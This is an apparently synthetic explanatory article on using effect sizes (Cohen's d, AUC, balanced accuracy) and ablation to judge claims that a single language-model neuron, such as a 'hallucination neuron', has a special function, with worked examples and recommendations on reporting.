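# Effect-size cutoffs for single neurons: when separated activations support a claim of special function

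## What a special-unit claim says

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Some of their best-known results are about a single component out of hundreds of thousands. They give a language model two kinds of input, find a component whose values differ between them, and name it after the difference. Papers have described "knowledge neurons", "safety neurons" and, since 2025, "hallucination neurons" (a hallucination is a fluent but false answer).

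Suppose a neuron is, on average, somewhat more active when a model answers a question wrongly than when it answers correctly. If the neuron is called a "hallucination neuron", most readers will think that it helps produce the false answers, or at least that no other neuron would serve as well in its place. The difference in averages establishes neither claim, and each needs its own experiments.

### Neurons, labels, probes and ablation

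A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Part of each layer is a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. Each neuron in this network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce a sum of 0.666. The nonlinear function in the example keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has a sum of about −3, so its activation is zero.

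Current models use a variant in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other, so activations can also be negative. Each activation then scales a fixed set of outgoing weights, and the layer adds the result to a running total that later layers use. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) count 348,160 such neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with 10,240 in each of 34 layers.

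A claim that a neuron differs between right and wrong answers requires labeled answers. In *H-Neurons*, the paper that introduced hallucination neurons, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model each trivia question ten times. They kept a question only if the model got it right all ten times or wrong all ten times, until they had 1,000 of each. This rule screens out lucky guesses and slips, and it limits the two classes to questions the model answers consistently right or consistently wrong. A neuron has an activation at each token of a response, so Gao and colleagues average over the tokens that state the answer. They average the neuron's share of its layer's output, because a large activation has little effect if the outgoing weights are small.

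The choice of the contrasting class matters as much. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. Comparing politicians with other people will also pick out a neuron for politics in general, and comparing them with random words will also pick out a neuron for people.

Once they have labels, researchers usually search with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the label. A sparse probe gives nearly every neuron a weight of zero. One way to build one is to limit the probe to a fixed number of neurons, perhaps just one. Gao and colleagues instead used an L1 penalty, which adds to the classifier's error a term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so that a neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. In Gemma 3 4B,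 their probe kept about one neuron in ten thousand. It classified 76.9% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Unlike a probe, ablation changes the model's computation. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value from another input, then runs the rest of the model and examines the output. Zero is the simplest choice, but an odd one for a neuron whose activation is never near zero in ordinary use. A milder version multiplies the activation by some factor.

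### Five claims

Someone who calls a unit a hallucination neuron may be making any of the following claims.

1. The unit's activations differ between the two classes.
2. The unit alone classifies well.
3. It classifies better than other units, and no other unit could replace it.
4. Changing the unit's activation changes the model's behaviour.
5. That change is specific to the behaviour in the unit's name.

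From here on, "special-unit claim" means a claim that one unit has a distinct role in some behaviour, beyond carrying some information about it. Such a claim needs the last three of the five. An invented neuron, K, shows how much the five differ.

Across 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, K's average activation is 1.1 on the wrong ones and 1.0 on the right ones. Within each class, its values form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. With this many examples, the gap is more than four times what chance would typically produce, so claim 1 is supported. That claim requires only labelled examples and an estimate of the error in the gap. But the two bell curves overlap almost completely. Calling an answer wrong whenever K exceeds 1.05, the best dividing line, is correct 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so claim 2 fails. To support claim 2, K would have to sort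 held-out answers well, meaning answers that weren't used to choose K or the dividing line.

Suppose K now averages 2.0 on wrong answers and everything else stays the same. The best dividing line sorts 84% of answers correctly, so claim 2 holds. But suppose K also has a near-copy, a neuron M whose activation rises and falls with K's on almost every input. M classifies just as well, so claim 3 fails, and a sparse probe may well hide the failure. For two exact copies, the L1 penalty is the same whether the probe puts all the weight on one or divides it between them, so chance differences in the sample can determine which neuron is selected. (An L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, is smaller when the weight is divided.) Cavus and colleagues looked for near-copies in Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 neurons that their probes selected over three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7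 with some neuron that the probe had not selected. When they refitted the probes on resampled data, the lists changed considerably, and under an L2 penalty at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed near the top. A large weight also doesn't mean that a neuron is the best classifier on its own. *Neuron 4288*, a web page on a replication in the same model, describes a neuron with the largest weight in its detector and two others that classify better alone.

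Claim 3 therefore has two parts. The first concerns K's rank, which can be settled by computing the same statistic for every neuron. The second is that nothing could replace K, and testing it requires measuring K's correlations with the other neurons and how much accuracy a probe loses when refitted without K.

The following sections use two statistics, Cohen's d and AUC. Cohen's d is the difference between the class means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. Both provide direct evidence about claims 1 and 2 and, if computed for all units, about the ranking half of claim 3. Neither provides direct evidence about claims 4 and 5, however large it is.

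Even if K had no near-copy and outranked every other neuron, its outgoing weights might be close to zero, or later layers might not use what it adds to the running total. Zeroing K would then leave all 2,000 answers unchanged, and claim 4 would fail. Similarly, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found sets of neurons that detected hallucinations well within a subject area, but zeroing them changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared two rankings of internal features (learned combinations of activations) in a model that judged statements true or false. The features that a truth probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those to which the model's verdict was most sensitive. Claim 4 therefore needs support from an intervention whose effect exceeds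 that of the same intervention on neurons picked at random from the same layers.

Finally, suppose K has a real effect. With K set to zero, the model gives only 500 of its 1,000 wrong answers, but it also declines to answer 500 of the 1,000 questions it used to get right. Claim 4 holds but claim 5 fails, because K affects whether the model answers at all, and false answers fell only because the model answered fewer questions. Noticing this requires checking the right answers too. Gao and colleagues similarly describe their own neurons as promoting over-compliance in general, because amplifying them also tended to make models accept false premises and carry out harmful instructions. Claim 5 can also hold. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron active on French text whose ablation made a model worse at predicting French but hardly affected it elsewhere.

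The claims are numbered, but a later one does not presuppose the earlier ones. Suppose K is exactly 1.0 on every input and later layers depend on that constant. K then separates nothing and its d is zero, but setting it to zero ruins the answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a less artificial case in image models that count objects. Replacing certain mid-layer values with those from another input changed the count, though probes could recover little about the count from those values. Values in the final layer showed the reverse pattern. So a small d counts against the first three claims but leaves the fourth open.

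### Why one neuron may be the wrong place to look

There are general reasons to doubt special-unit claims before measuring anything. The older reason is that a network can hold a piece of information as a pattern across many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this idea, called distributed representation, to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. If a model represents its own uncertainty this way, we should expect many neurons to differ a little between right and wrong answers. K in its first version, with its gap of 0.1, would be one of these neurons.

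The other reason is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic. A model can use far more features of text than a layer has neurons, so if every feature makes some neuron respond, neurons must respond to more than one feature on average. Researchers call this packing of many features into fewer dimensions superposition.

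Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to either word without the other. For each of 21 compounds, they found many single neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. On those examples, the evidence for claim 2 looked very strong. But when they tested the neurons on a much wider body of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons did single out "social security", because the three happened to overlap on that phrase and on little else.

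Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report the same thing on a larger scale. They probed neurons for 1,500 two-word phrases and obtained a mean AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. They then looked up the passage of ordinary text on which each selected neuron was most active. That passage contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for learned features. An AUC measures separation only on the examples tested, and a neuron that separates two classes in a laboratory set may respond mostly to something else in normal use. Even an excellent score on trivia questions would therefore not show what else K responds to.

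Such findings led much of the field to stop treating neurons as the units of analysis. The main replacement is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features from a larger set, with only a few active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that 82% of the learned features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. On inspection, randomly chosen neurons were also harder to interpret than randomly chosen features and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

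### The case for neurons

The rejection of neurons now looks too sweeping. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with learned features for circuit tracing, the search for a small set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". A good circuit preserves that preference when everything outside it is set to its average, and ablating the circuit removes the preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 feed-forward neurons met both criteria nearly perfectly, and neuron circuits were as small as circuits of learned features.

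Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the output of the feed-forward network, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations themselves, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence on the model's output closed the remaining gap with learned features.

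This answers the objection that neurons are the wrong things to make claims about. It gives much less support to a claim about any one neuron, because a circuit of 200 neurons is a small share of a model but still far more than one. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues list the size of such circuits among their limitations. By scaling a single neuron, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. However, they chose that neuron for its estimated influence on the output, not for a difference between class averages.

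Shabalin and Piotrowski's results help reconcile the two bodies of evidence. At their highest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as consistent in meaning as learned features, but over the full range of activations they were clearly less consistent. Cohen's d is computed from the full range, so K might have one clear meaning on the few inputs where it is most active and still show a modest d. The many middling activations, where its meanings mix, dominate both averages.

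## Measuring separation with Cohen's d and AUC

Cohen's d and AUC both measure separation, which is how far apart a unit's activations are on two classes of input. One class is called the positives and the other the negatives. For a supposed hallucination neuron, the positives are wrong answers and the negatives are right answers.

Here is an invented example small enough to compute Cohen's d and AUC by hand. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.9, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 on four wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 on four right answers.

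### Cohen's d

The class averages are 1.5 and 1.0, a gap of 0.5. Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on how much the activations vary within each class, so Cohen's d divides the gap by a standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual formula for two independent groups:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

s = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) )

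Here m₁, s₁ and n₁ are the mean, standard deviation and number of the positives, and m₀, s₀ and n₀ are the same for the negatives. The pooled standard deviation, s, combines the spread of the two classes and gives more weight to the larger class. In the example, the squared distances from the class mean add up to 0.74 for the wrong answers and 0.52 for the right ones. Their sum, 1.26, divided by 6 is 0.21, and s is the square root of that, 0.458. So d is 0.5/0.458, or 1.09.

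Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare neurons whose activations differ a hundredfold in scale. In small samples, d overestimates the effect size on average. Hedges' correction multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₀) − 9), which is 0.87 for eight activations in total and reduces a d of 1.09 to 0.95. With 1,000 inputs per class, the factor is 0.9996, so the correction is unnecessary.

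Sampling error is a bigger problem. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a study of whether language models can control their own activations, use this formula for the standard error of d:

SE = √( (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)) )

The first term comes from the error in the two means and the second from the error in the standard deviation. A 95% interval runs from d − 1.96 × SE to d + 1.96 × SE. For the eight activations, the standard error is 0.76, so the interval runs from −0.39 to 2.58. Because this includes negative values, the neuron might be less active on wrong answers. With 100 inputs per class, a measured d of 0.5 has an interval from 0.22 to 0.78. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of d takes about 800 inputs per class. The first version of neuron K has a d of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. With 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, its interval runs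 from 0.11 to 0.29.

Small samples are especially misleading when researchers report only significant results. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) works through a study with 33 people per group and a true d of 0.2. Only estimates above 0.49 or below -0.49 reach significance, so significant results overstate the true difference about threefold on average.

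The formula for the standard error also assumes independent inputs, and ten answers to one question are not independent. A researcher who asks each question ten times and enters every answer separately may report a standard error that is, at worst, about three times too small. Averaging each question's ten answers first avoids this problem but changes d. If all the variation within a class were independent noise between answers, averaging would cut the standard deviation to about a third and raise a d of 0.2 to 0.63. Altoè and colleagues point out more generally that the pooled standard deviation partly reflects how accurate the measurement is. Readers therefore need to know what counted as one observation to interpret d.

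Lakens adds that several different quantities are called Cohen's d. When each positive has a matching negative, such as the same question under two prompts, a paired version of d divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which is small when matched activations rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, data with an ordinary d of 0.2 have a paired d of 0.45. Aoki and colleagues also had matched inputs and used a paired test for significance, but they divided by the ordinary pooled standard deviation, which keeps their d comparable with values from unmatched classes.

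### AUC

We find the AUC of the eight activations by comparing every wrong answer with every right one, which makes 16 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the wrong answer has the higher activation and 0.5 if the two are tied. The wrong answer at 0.9 is above the right answer at 0.5, tied with the one at 0.9 and below the other two, so it scores 1.5. The wrong answer at 1.4 is above three of the four right answers and scores 3. Those at 1.6 and 2.1 are above all four and score 4 each. The total is 12.5 out of 16, so the AUC is 0.78.

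The total, 12.5, is also the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one class tends to have higher values than the other. If the neuron did not distinguish the classes, the expected total would be half the number of pairs, here 8. The test gives the probability that the total would then be at least as far from 8 as 12.5 is. AUC is this statistic divided by the number of pairs. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) states this equivalence for the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, another form of the same test.

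The rank form also takes less computation. We sort all eight activations and number them from the lowest, giving tied values their average rank. The wrong answers have ranks 2.5, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 22.5. Subtracting 10, the lowest possible sum of four ranks, leaves 12.5 again. With 1,000 inputs per class, sorting 2,000 numbers replaces a million comparisons, which matters when computing AUC for every neuron in a model.

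AUC stands for area under the curve. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the activation threshold varies. Each threshold flags every input whose activation exceeds it. Recall is the share of positives flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives flagged. Both rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold drops from the highest activation to the lowest. The area under the curve equals the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher activation.

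An AUC below 0.5 means that the unit is less active on the positives. An AUC of 0.3 is as informative as 0.7, and a d of −0.5 is as informative as 0.5, so researchers should keep the direction of the effect when they report either measure.

AUC needs an interval as well. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* gives the variance, in a passage on AUC estimates, as

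[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(P₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(P₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where A is the AUC, P₁ is the probability that two random positives both exceed one random negative, and P₂ is the probability that one random positive exceeds two random negatives. Researchers can estimate both by counting triples in the data. For K in its first version, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.58.

### When one number gives the other

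Suppose the activations in the two classes are normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. Then Cohen's d is (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, and the other measures of separation can be calculated from d.

Take AUC first. Draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative from the positive. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ₁ − μ₀. Its variance is σ² + σ², because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is σ√2. The positive has the higher activation whenever the difference is above zero, and the mean of the difference lies d/√2 standard deviations above zero. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, we get

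AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Next comes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a threshold sorts correctly. Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences*, prove that no threshold does better than the midpoint between the two means when the classes are equally common. The reason is that the curves cross only there, so on each side of the midpoint one class is always the better guess. The midpoint is half of d from either mean, measured in standard deviations, so it sorts a share Φ(d/2) of each class correctly:

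best balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Finally, the overlap is the area that lies under both curves. To the left of the midpoint the curve for the positives is lower, and the area under it is Φ(−d/2). The right side contributes the same amount:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

| d | AUC | Best balanced accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 59.9% | 80.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 65.5% | 68.9% |
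| 1.0 | 0.760 | 69.1% | 61.7% |
| 2.0 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 31.7% |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled the first three values of d small, medium and large. Even at d = 0.8, the best threshold misclassifies about a third of the inputs. The rows for 0.2 and 2.0 correspond to the two versions of K.

A distributed representation can sort answers well even if every neuron in it belongs in the top row. If many neurons separate the classes independently and with equal strength, the d of their sum grows with the square root of their number. A hundred such neurons, each with a d of 0.2, have a joint d of 2.0 and sort 84% of the answers correctly. Neurons in a real model are correlated, so it would take more of them to reach that d.

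When the bell-curve assumption holds, AUC can be calculated from d as Φ(d/√2), so the two measures count as one piece of evidence. *Anchor 1 appendix*, a web page about neuron 4288 in Gemma 3 4B, lists an AUC of 0.590 and a d of 0.326 as the results of two separate tests. The formula gives an AUC of 0.591 for that d, so failing both tests counts as only one failure.

The formulas predict AUC with varying accuracy. Austin and Steyerberg tested them on 9,298 heart-attack patients, using age to predict death within 30 days. The measured AUC was 0.759. A version of the formula that allows the two classes to have different spreads predicted 0.760, and one that assumes equal spreads, computed from the fitted regression, predicted 0.790. In their simulations with skewed and flat distributions, the predictions were most accurate for flat (uniform) data and least accurate for log-normal data, which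 have a long tail of high values.

Cavus and colleagues report both AUC and balanced accuracy for six hallucination detectors, each a sparse probe of two to nine neurons, so the conversion can be checked on language models too. On biomedical questions, the detector for Gemma 3 4B had an AUC of 0.974, which converts to a balanced accuracy of 91.5%, and they measured 91.6%. The agreement was worse for the two weakest detectors, both built for general questions from the web. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, an AUC of 0.612 converts to 58.0%, but the measured figure was 53.2%. A badly placed threshold could explain this shortfall, but not the result for the other detector, in Gemma 3 4B. Its AUC of 0.628 converts to 59.1%, and the measured balanced accuracy was higher, at 62.9%, so its scores probably do not follow two similar bell curves.

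### Two units on which they disagree

Cohen's d and AUC are both worth reporting because many activations are not normally distributed. For normal distributions, AUC equals Φ(d/√2), so either statistic can be calculated from the other. A gap between the measured AUC and Φ(d/√2) therefore gives some information about the shape of the distributions.

If a unit's activation is 10 on a tenth of the positives and 0 on every other input, the positives have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and the negatives have a mean and standard deviation of 0. With equal classes, the pooled standard deviation is √(9/2), or 2.12, so d is 0.47. If both distributions were normal, that d would give an AUC of 0.63. But in nine out of ten pairs of one positive and one negative, both activations are 0, and each tie counts half, so the AUC is 0.1 + 0.45, or 0.55.

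This on-off unit is active only on positives, even though its AUC is close to chance. For a unit with the same d but normally distributed activations, a threshold high enough to flag only 10% of positives would still flag 4% of negatives. If wrong answers came in several kinds, the on-off unit might respond to only one kind, and a researcher who screened neurons by AUC alone would discard it.

The value of d isn't much of a guide here either. It would be 0.47 whether the unit's activation was 10 or 10,000, since the gap and the standard deviation grow together. When the classes have very different spreads, Lakens recommends Glass's Δ, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of only one class. For this unit, Δ is 0.33 with the positives' standard deviation and undefined with the negatives', which is zero. The useful description is that the unit is active on 10% of the positives and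 none of the negatives.

For a unit with only two possible activations, AUC always equals balanced accuracy, and here both are 0.55. The puzzling detector in Gemma 3 4B may have behaved much like such a unit. Its AUC was 0.628 and its balanced accuracy was 0.629, about what we would expect if its four neurons did little more than sort answers into two groups.

In the second disagreement, d instead implies a lower AUC than the actual one. Suppose the natural logarithm of a unit's activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes, and a mean of 0 for the negatives and 2 for the positives. On the log scale, d is 1.0 and the AUC is 0.76. On the raw scale, the means are 7.4 and 54.6, and the standard deviations are about 54 and 400. The pooled standard deviation is 285, so d is only 0.17, which would convert to an AUC of 0.55.

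A few enormous activations cause this. About 84% of the positives lie below their own class mean. In a sample of 1,000 positives, the single highest activation typically accounts for nearly a tenth of that mean and a larger share of the variance. The raw d will therefore vary a good deal between samples, and the usual formula for its standard error, which is suited to roughly bell-shaped data, will not capture this variation. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recomputes d, is safer, but it also works less well when d depends so heavily on the few highest values.

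The AUC is 0.76 on either scale because taking logs doesn't change the order of the activations. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, notes that the AUC stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a scale. Logs often can't be used anyway, because neurons in current models can have negative activations.

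Using the raw d is still reasonable, because later layers use the raw activation, not its logarithm or rank. The raw means are therefore relevant to how much more the neuron adds to the running total on wrong answers. AUC is a better guide to how well someone could tell wrong answers from right ones by looking at the neuron.

### Significant differences and poor classifiers

A common mistake is to skip both statistics and conclude that a neuron's activation separates right answers from wrong ones because the difference in means is statistically significant. Psychologists have made the same mistake with reaction times and brain scans, where it is well documented.

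In 2014 ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney published a study concluding that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of two suspects, one lying and one telling the truth. When asked directly who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time. In another task, a photograph of one suspect flashed up too briefly for them to notice, and they then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories. They were faster when the word fitted the suspect. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers took it as evidence of accurate unconscious judgement.

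Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed the data, using reaction time to classify whether the word in each trial fit the suspect. Average reaction times for the two kinds of trial differed by 4.4 milliseconds, and the standard deviation of single trials was 146.5 milliseconds, so d was 0.03. A threshold at each participant's median reaction time classified 50.6% of trials correctly, matching the accuracy given by Φ(d/2), so unconscious lie detection was as close to chance as conscious lie detection.

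The difference was significant because there were so many trials. Each of the 66 participants had about 180 trials of each type. Averaging that many measurements shrinks the error in the difference to about 2 milliseconds, and the 4.4-millisecond difference is more than twice that. More trials would have shrunk the error further, but they would not have made any single trial easier to classify. The original study reported a Cohen's d of 0.27, but that measured how consistently the participants' individual d values differed from zero. The relevant figure for classifying trials was 0.03.

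Zerweck, Kao and colleagues use birth weight to make the same point in *Number processing outside awareness* (2021). Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, or a quarter of a standard deviation. With 3,000 babies of each sex, any test will detect the difference. Yet someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight would be right only 55% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to neurons. With 1,000 inputs per class, any neuron whose d exceeds 0.09 differs significantly between classes at the 5% level, yet its best threshold may sort only 51.7% of inputs correctly. With 10,000 per class, a neuron can reach significance when its best threshold sorts only 50.6% correctly. Significance is therefore a weaker reason to call a neuron a detector when the dataset is larger.

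Aoki and colleagues had a language model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they applied a probe, for example one for positive sentiment, to the model's activations and gave the model a score, which rose with the probe's output in one condition and fell with it in another. If the model could control its activations to get a higher score, the probe's output should end up higher in the first condition. They tested both the probe's output and the model's own report of the sentence's sentiment, morality or truth across four models, three datasets and five layers. Of 120 tests, 45 were significant in the expected direction, but every effect size was below 0.5. They concluded that the models had no reliable control, which the number of significant tests alone would not have suggested.

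Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, reanalysed 16 brain-imaging studies that had inferred unconscious processing from a significant difference in brain activity. They estimated how well the brain activity classified the stimulus and compared that with how well participants classified it when asked. Only eight of 80 experimental conditions supported the original inference, even though the reanalysis favoured it wherever there was a choice. The reanalysis relied partly on guesswork, because most studies had not published single-trial data and they had to estimate the trial-level noise from one complete dataset.

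The inference to unconscious processing can still be right. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* converted reaction times into classification accuracy, compared the two measures directly, and found evidence for unconscious processing. A difference can be significant whether classification is good or close to chance, so researchers have to measure classification accuracy.

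### Rare classes, thresholds and confounds

A reader deciding whether to trust a detector also needs to know its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really positives, which d and AUC do not measure even when computed correctly. Precision depends on how common the positives are, whereas AUC does not, and d does only through the class weights in the pooled standard deviation. The second version of K has a d of 2 and an AUC of 0.92, and the midpoint threshold flags 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. On the balanced test set, 84% of the flagged answers are wrong. With the same d and AUC, precision would fall to 22% if only 5% of answers were wrong in ordinary use, and to 5% if only 1% were.

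The on-off unit is safer, but less so than it seems. Even if it did not fire on any of the 1,000 negatives in the test set, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. The unit also misses nine out of ten wrong answers, so if one answer in a thousand were wrong, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would reduce its precision to about 3%.

AUC averages over all thresholds, but anyone using a detector has to choose one. The on-off unit has an AUC of 0.55. A bell-curve unit with the same AUC catches fewer than 2% of the positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the on-off unit catches 10% with no false alarms.

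The best threshold also depends on the share of positives. When 5% of answers are wrong, the threshold that minimises total errors for K's second version is well above the midpoint. It catches only 32% of the wrong answers, but 71% of the answers it flags are wrong. Its overall error rate is 4%, compared with 5% for flagging nothing. For the first version, with a d of 0.2, this threshold would be about 15 standard deviations above the midpoint, so it is best to ignore the neuron.

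Confounds are harder to spot because they can produce a large d and a high AUC at the same time. For example, a neuron might respond only to answer length, active on long answers and silent on short ones. If 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right answers are long, its d is 0.87 and its AUC is 0.70, and it would look better than most candidates on both statistics. But among long answers alone, or short answers alone, it would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Topic can have the same effect if a model gets most sports questions wrong and most geography questions right.

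Researchers can check for this by recomputing both statistics within groups of similar length or topic, or by matching the classes before measuring. Aoki and colleagues designed their experiment to remove a confound of this kind. In an earlier study, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had asked models to imitate sentences with a given label, such as morally good ones, and found that the probe's output moved in the requested direction. But a model can do this by writing about kindness, and the words will then raise the probe's output. Aoki and colleagues required the same sentence every time, so differences in wording could not affect the comparison. They also included a condition with random scores. The probe's output for sentiment rose over the 50 turns in that condition too, so a researcher who compared the first turn with the last would have mistaken a general drift for control.

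Both statistics can also miss a real separation. Suppose a unit has a mean of 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 on right answers and 3 on wrong ones. Then d is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. But very high and very low activations both indicate a wrong answer, and labeling an answer wrong whenever its activation is more than about 1.6 from zero gives a balanced accuracy of 74%. A histogram would make the difference in spread obvious.

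### What to report

A report on a unit's separation should give d and AUC with their 95% intervals, the number of inputs in each class, and what counted as one observation. Researchers should say if they transformed the activations or used a paired version of d. They should also include a histogram of the activations, with the two classes in different colours, and state the share of exact zeros, because a single tall bar can hide them. If the activations have a long tail, a second histogram on a log scale helps.

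Papers should also state a threshold and give the precision and recall at that threshold for a stated share of positives. The threshold has to be chosen on different data from the data used to test it. In the lie-detection study, Franz and von Luxburg also tried every threshold for each participant and kept the one that did best on that participant's own trials, which gave an accuracy of 53.7%. When they chose the threshold on half of the trials and tested it on the other half, the accuracy was 49.3%.

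For the first version of K, with one activation from each of 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, d is 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) and the AUC is 0.556 (0.53 to 0.58). The histogram has two bell curves that almost coincide. At a threshold of 1.05, recall is 54%. Precision at that threshold is also 54% if half of all answers are wrong, but only 6% if one in twenty is.

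## Choosing a cutoff for one unit among many

Judging whether neuron K's d of 0.20 is large enough requires a cutoff. Researchers can base it on a convention from another field, the accuracy that the claim implies, the largest d that chance would produce, or the d values of other units in the same model. These cutoffs can differ more than tenfold for the same neuron and data because each is meant to prevent a different mistake.

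### Cohen's small, medium and large

Cohen published his labels in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, a book that helps psychologists decide how many people to study. That calculation requires a guess at the effect size, and Cohen offered 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to readers who had no better estimate. He illustrated these values with girls' heights, which differ by about 0.2 between ages 15 and 16, about 0.5 between 14 and 18, and about 0.8 between 13 and 18. He noted that a careful observer can see a difference of 0.5. Cohen warned that the labels depend on the field and its methods. In 1981 Gene Glass and two co-authors objected to attaching adjectives to any range of d, because the worth of an effect depends on its costs and what the alternatives achieve.

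In psychology, measurement error adds to the standard deviation, which shrinks d. Activations have almost no measurement error, because the same text gives the same value every time. The researcher also decides how much the texts vary. Activations on prompts built from one template, with only the feature of interest changed, have a small standard deviation and can easily give a d that would be remarkable in a study of people. For comparison, Altoè and colleagues take 0.35 as a reasonable average effect for a psychological study when nothing else is known.

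The labels also encourage readers to treat size as importance. In *Functional neuroanatomy of meditation*, Fox, Dixon and colleagues (2016) pooled brain-imaging studies and found average effects of 0.59 for activations and −0.74 for deactivations. They called both medium and said they suggested practical significance. But a d of 0.59 in a brain region doesn't show that meditation changes anything a person would notice. To know whether 0.59 is even medium for that region, we would have to know how large an effect other tasks have on it.

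Cohen's readers were mostly planning to test a measure they had already chosen, but an interpretability researcher may be looking at the best of 348,160 units. Cohen's effect-size labels don't account for that selection. A conventional cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, and its only advantage is that a researcher can't easily adjust a well-known number to suit the result.

### The accuracy that the claim implies

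If the claim is that one neuron detects wrong answers by itself, the cutoff follows from how good a detector it has to be. Running the bell-curve conversion backwards, a neuron that sorts a share p of answers correctly needs

d = 2Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

| Balanced accuracy claimed | d needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 |
| 70% | 1.05 |
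| 75% | 1.35 |
| 80% | 1.68 |
| 90% | 2.56 |

Even Cohen's "large" effect is too small for most uses of the word "detector". Gao and colleagues' sparse probe in Gemma 3 4B classified 76.9% of answers correctly, and a single neuron would need a d of about 1.47 to match it. A probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 62.0%, which corresponds to a d of 0.61. So a single neuron just above a cutoff of 0.5 would classify answers less accurately than a few dozen neurons picked at random.

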